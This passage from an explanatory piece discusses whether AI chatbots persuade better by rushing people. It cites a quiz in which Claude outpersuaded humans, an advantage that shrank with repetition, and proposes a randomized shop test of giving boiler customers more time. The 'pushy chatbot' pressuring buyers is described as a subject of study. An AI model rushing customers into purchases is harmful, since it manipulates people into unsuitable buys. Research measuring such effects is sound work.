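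Pace could matter more or less in ordinary life than in these experiments. Participants are paid to sit through a conversation, while a customer who feels rushed can close the window. But a customer reading on her phone at a bus stop has less attention to spare than a paid participant. Repeated exposure could also change the effect. In the quiz, Claude's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. Someone who meets the same pushy chatbot every week might likewise learn to resist being rushed.

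A shop could run a more realistic test by giving a random half of its own customers *more* time than usual, since hurrying them for research would be wrong. Its chatbot could pause before replying, or offer to email the quotation and suggest showing it to someone else. The shop would then count how many visitors per thousand in each half bought a boiler and kept it past the fourteen-day cancellation period. An independent engineer would judge whether a sample of the buyers had chosen a suitable boiler at a fair price. The extra time helped customers if it mainly put off people who would have bought something unsuitable. If it put off just as many who needed a boiler, the usual pace was doing them little harm.
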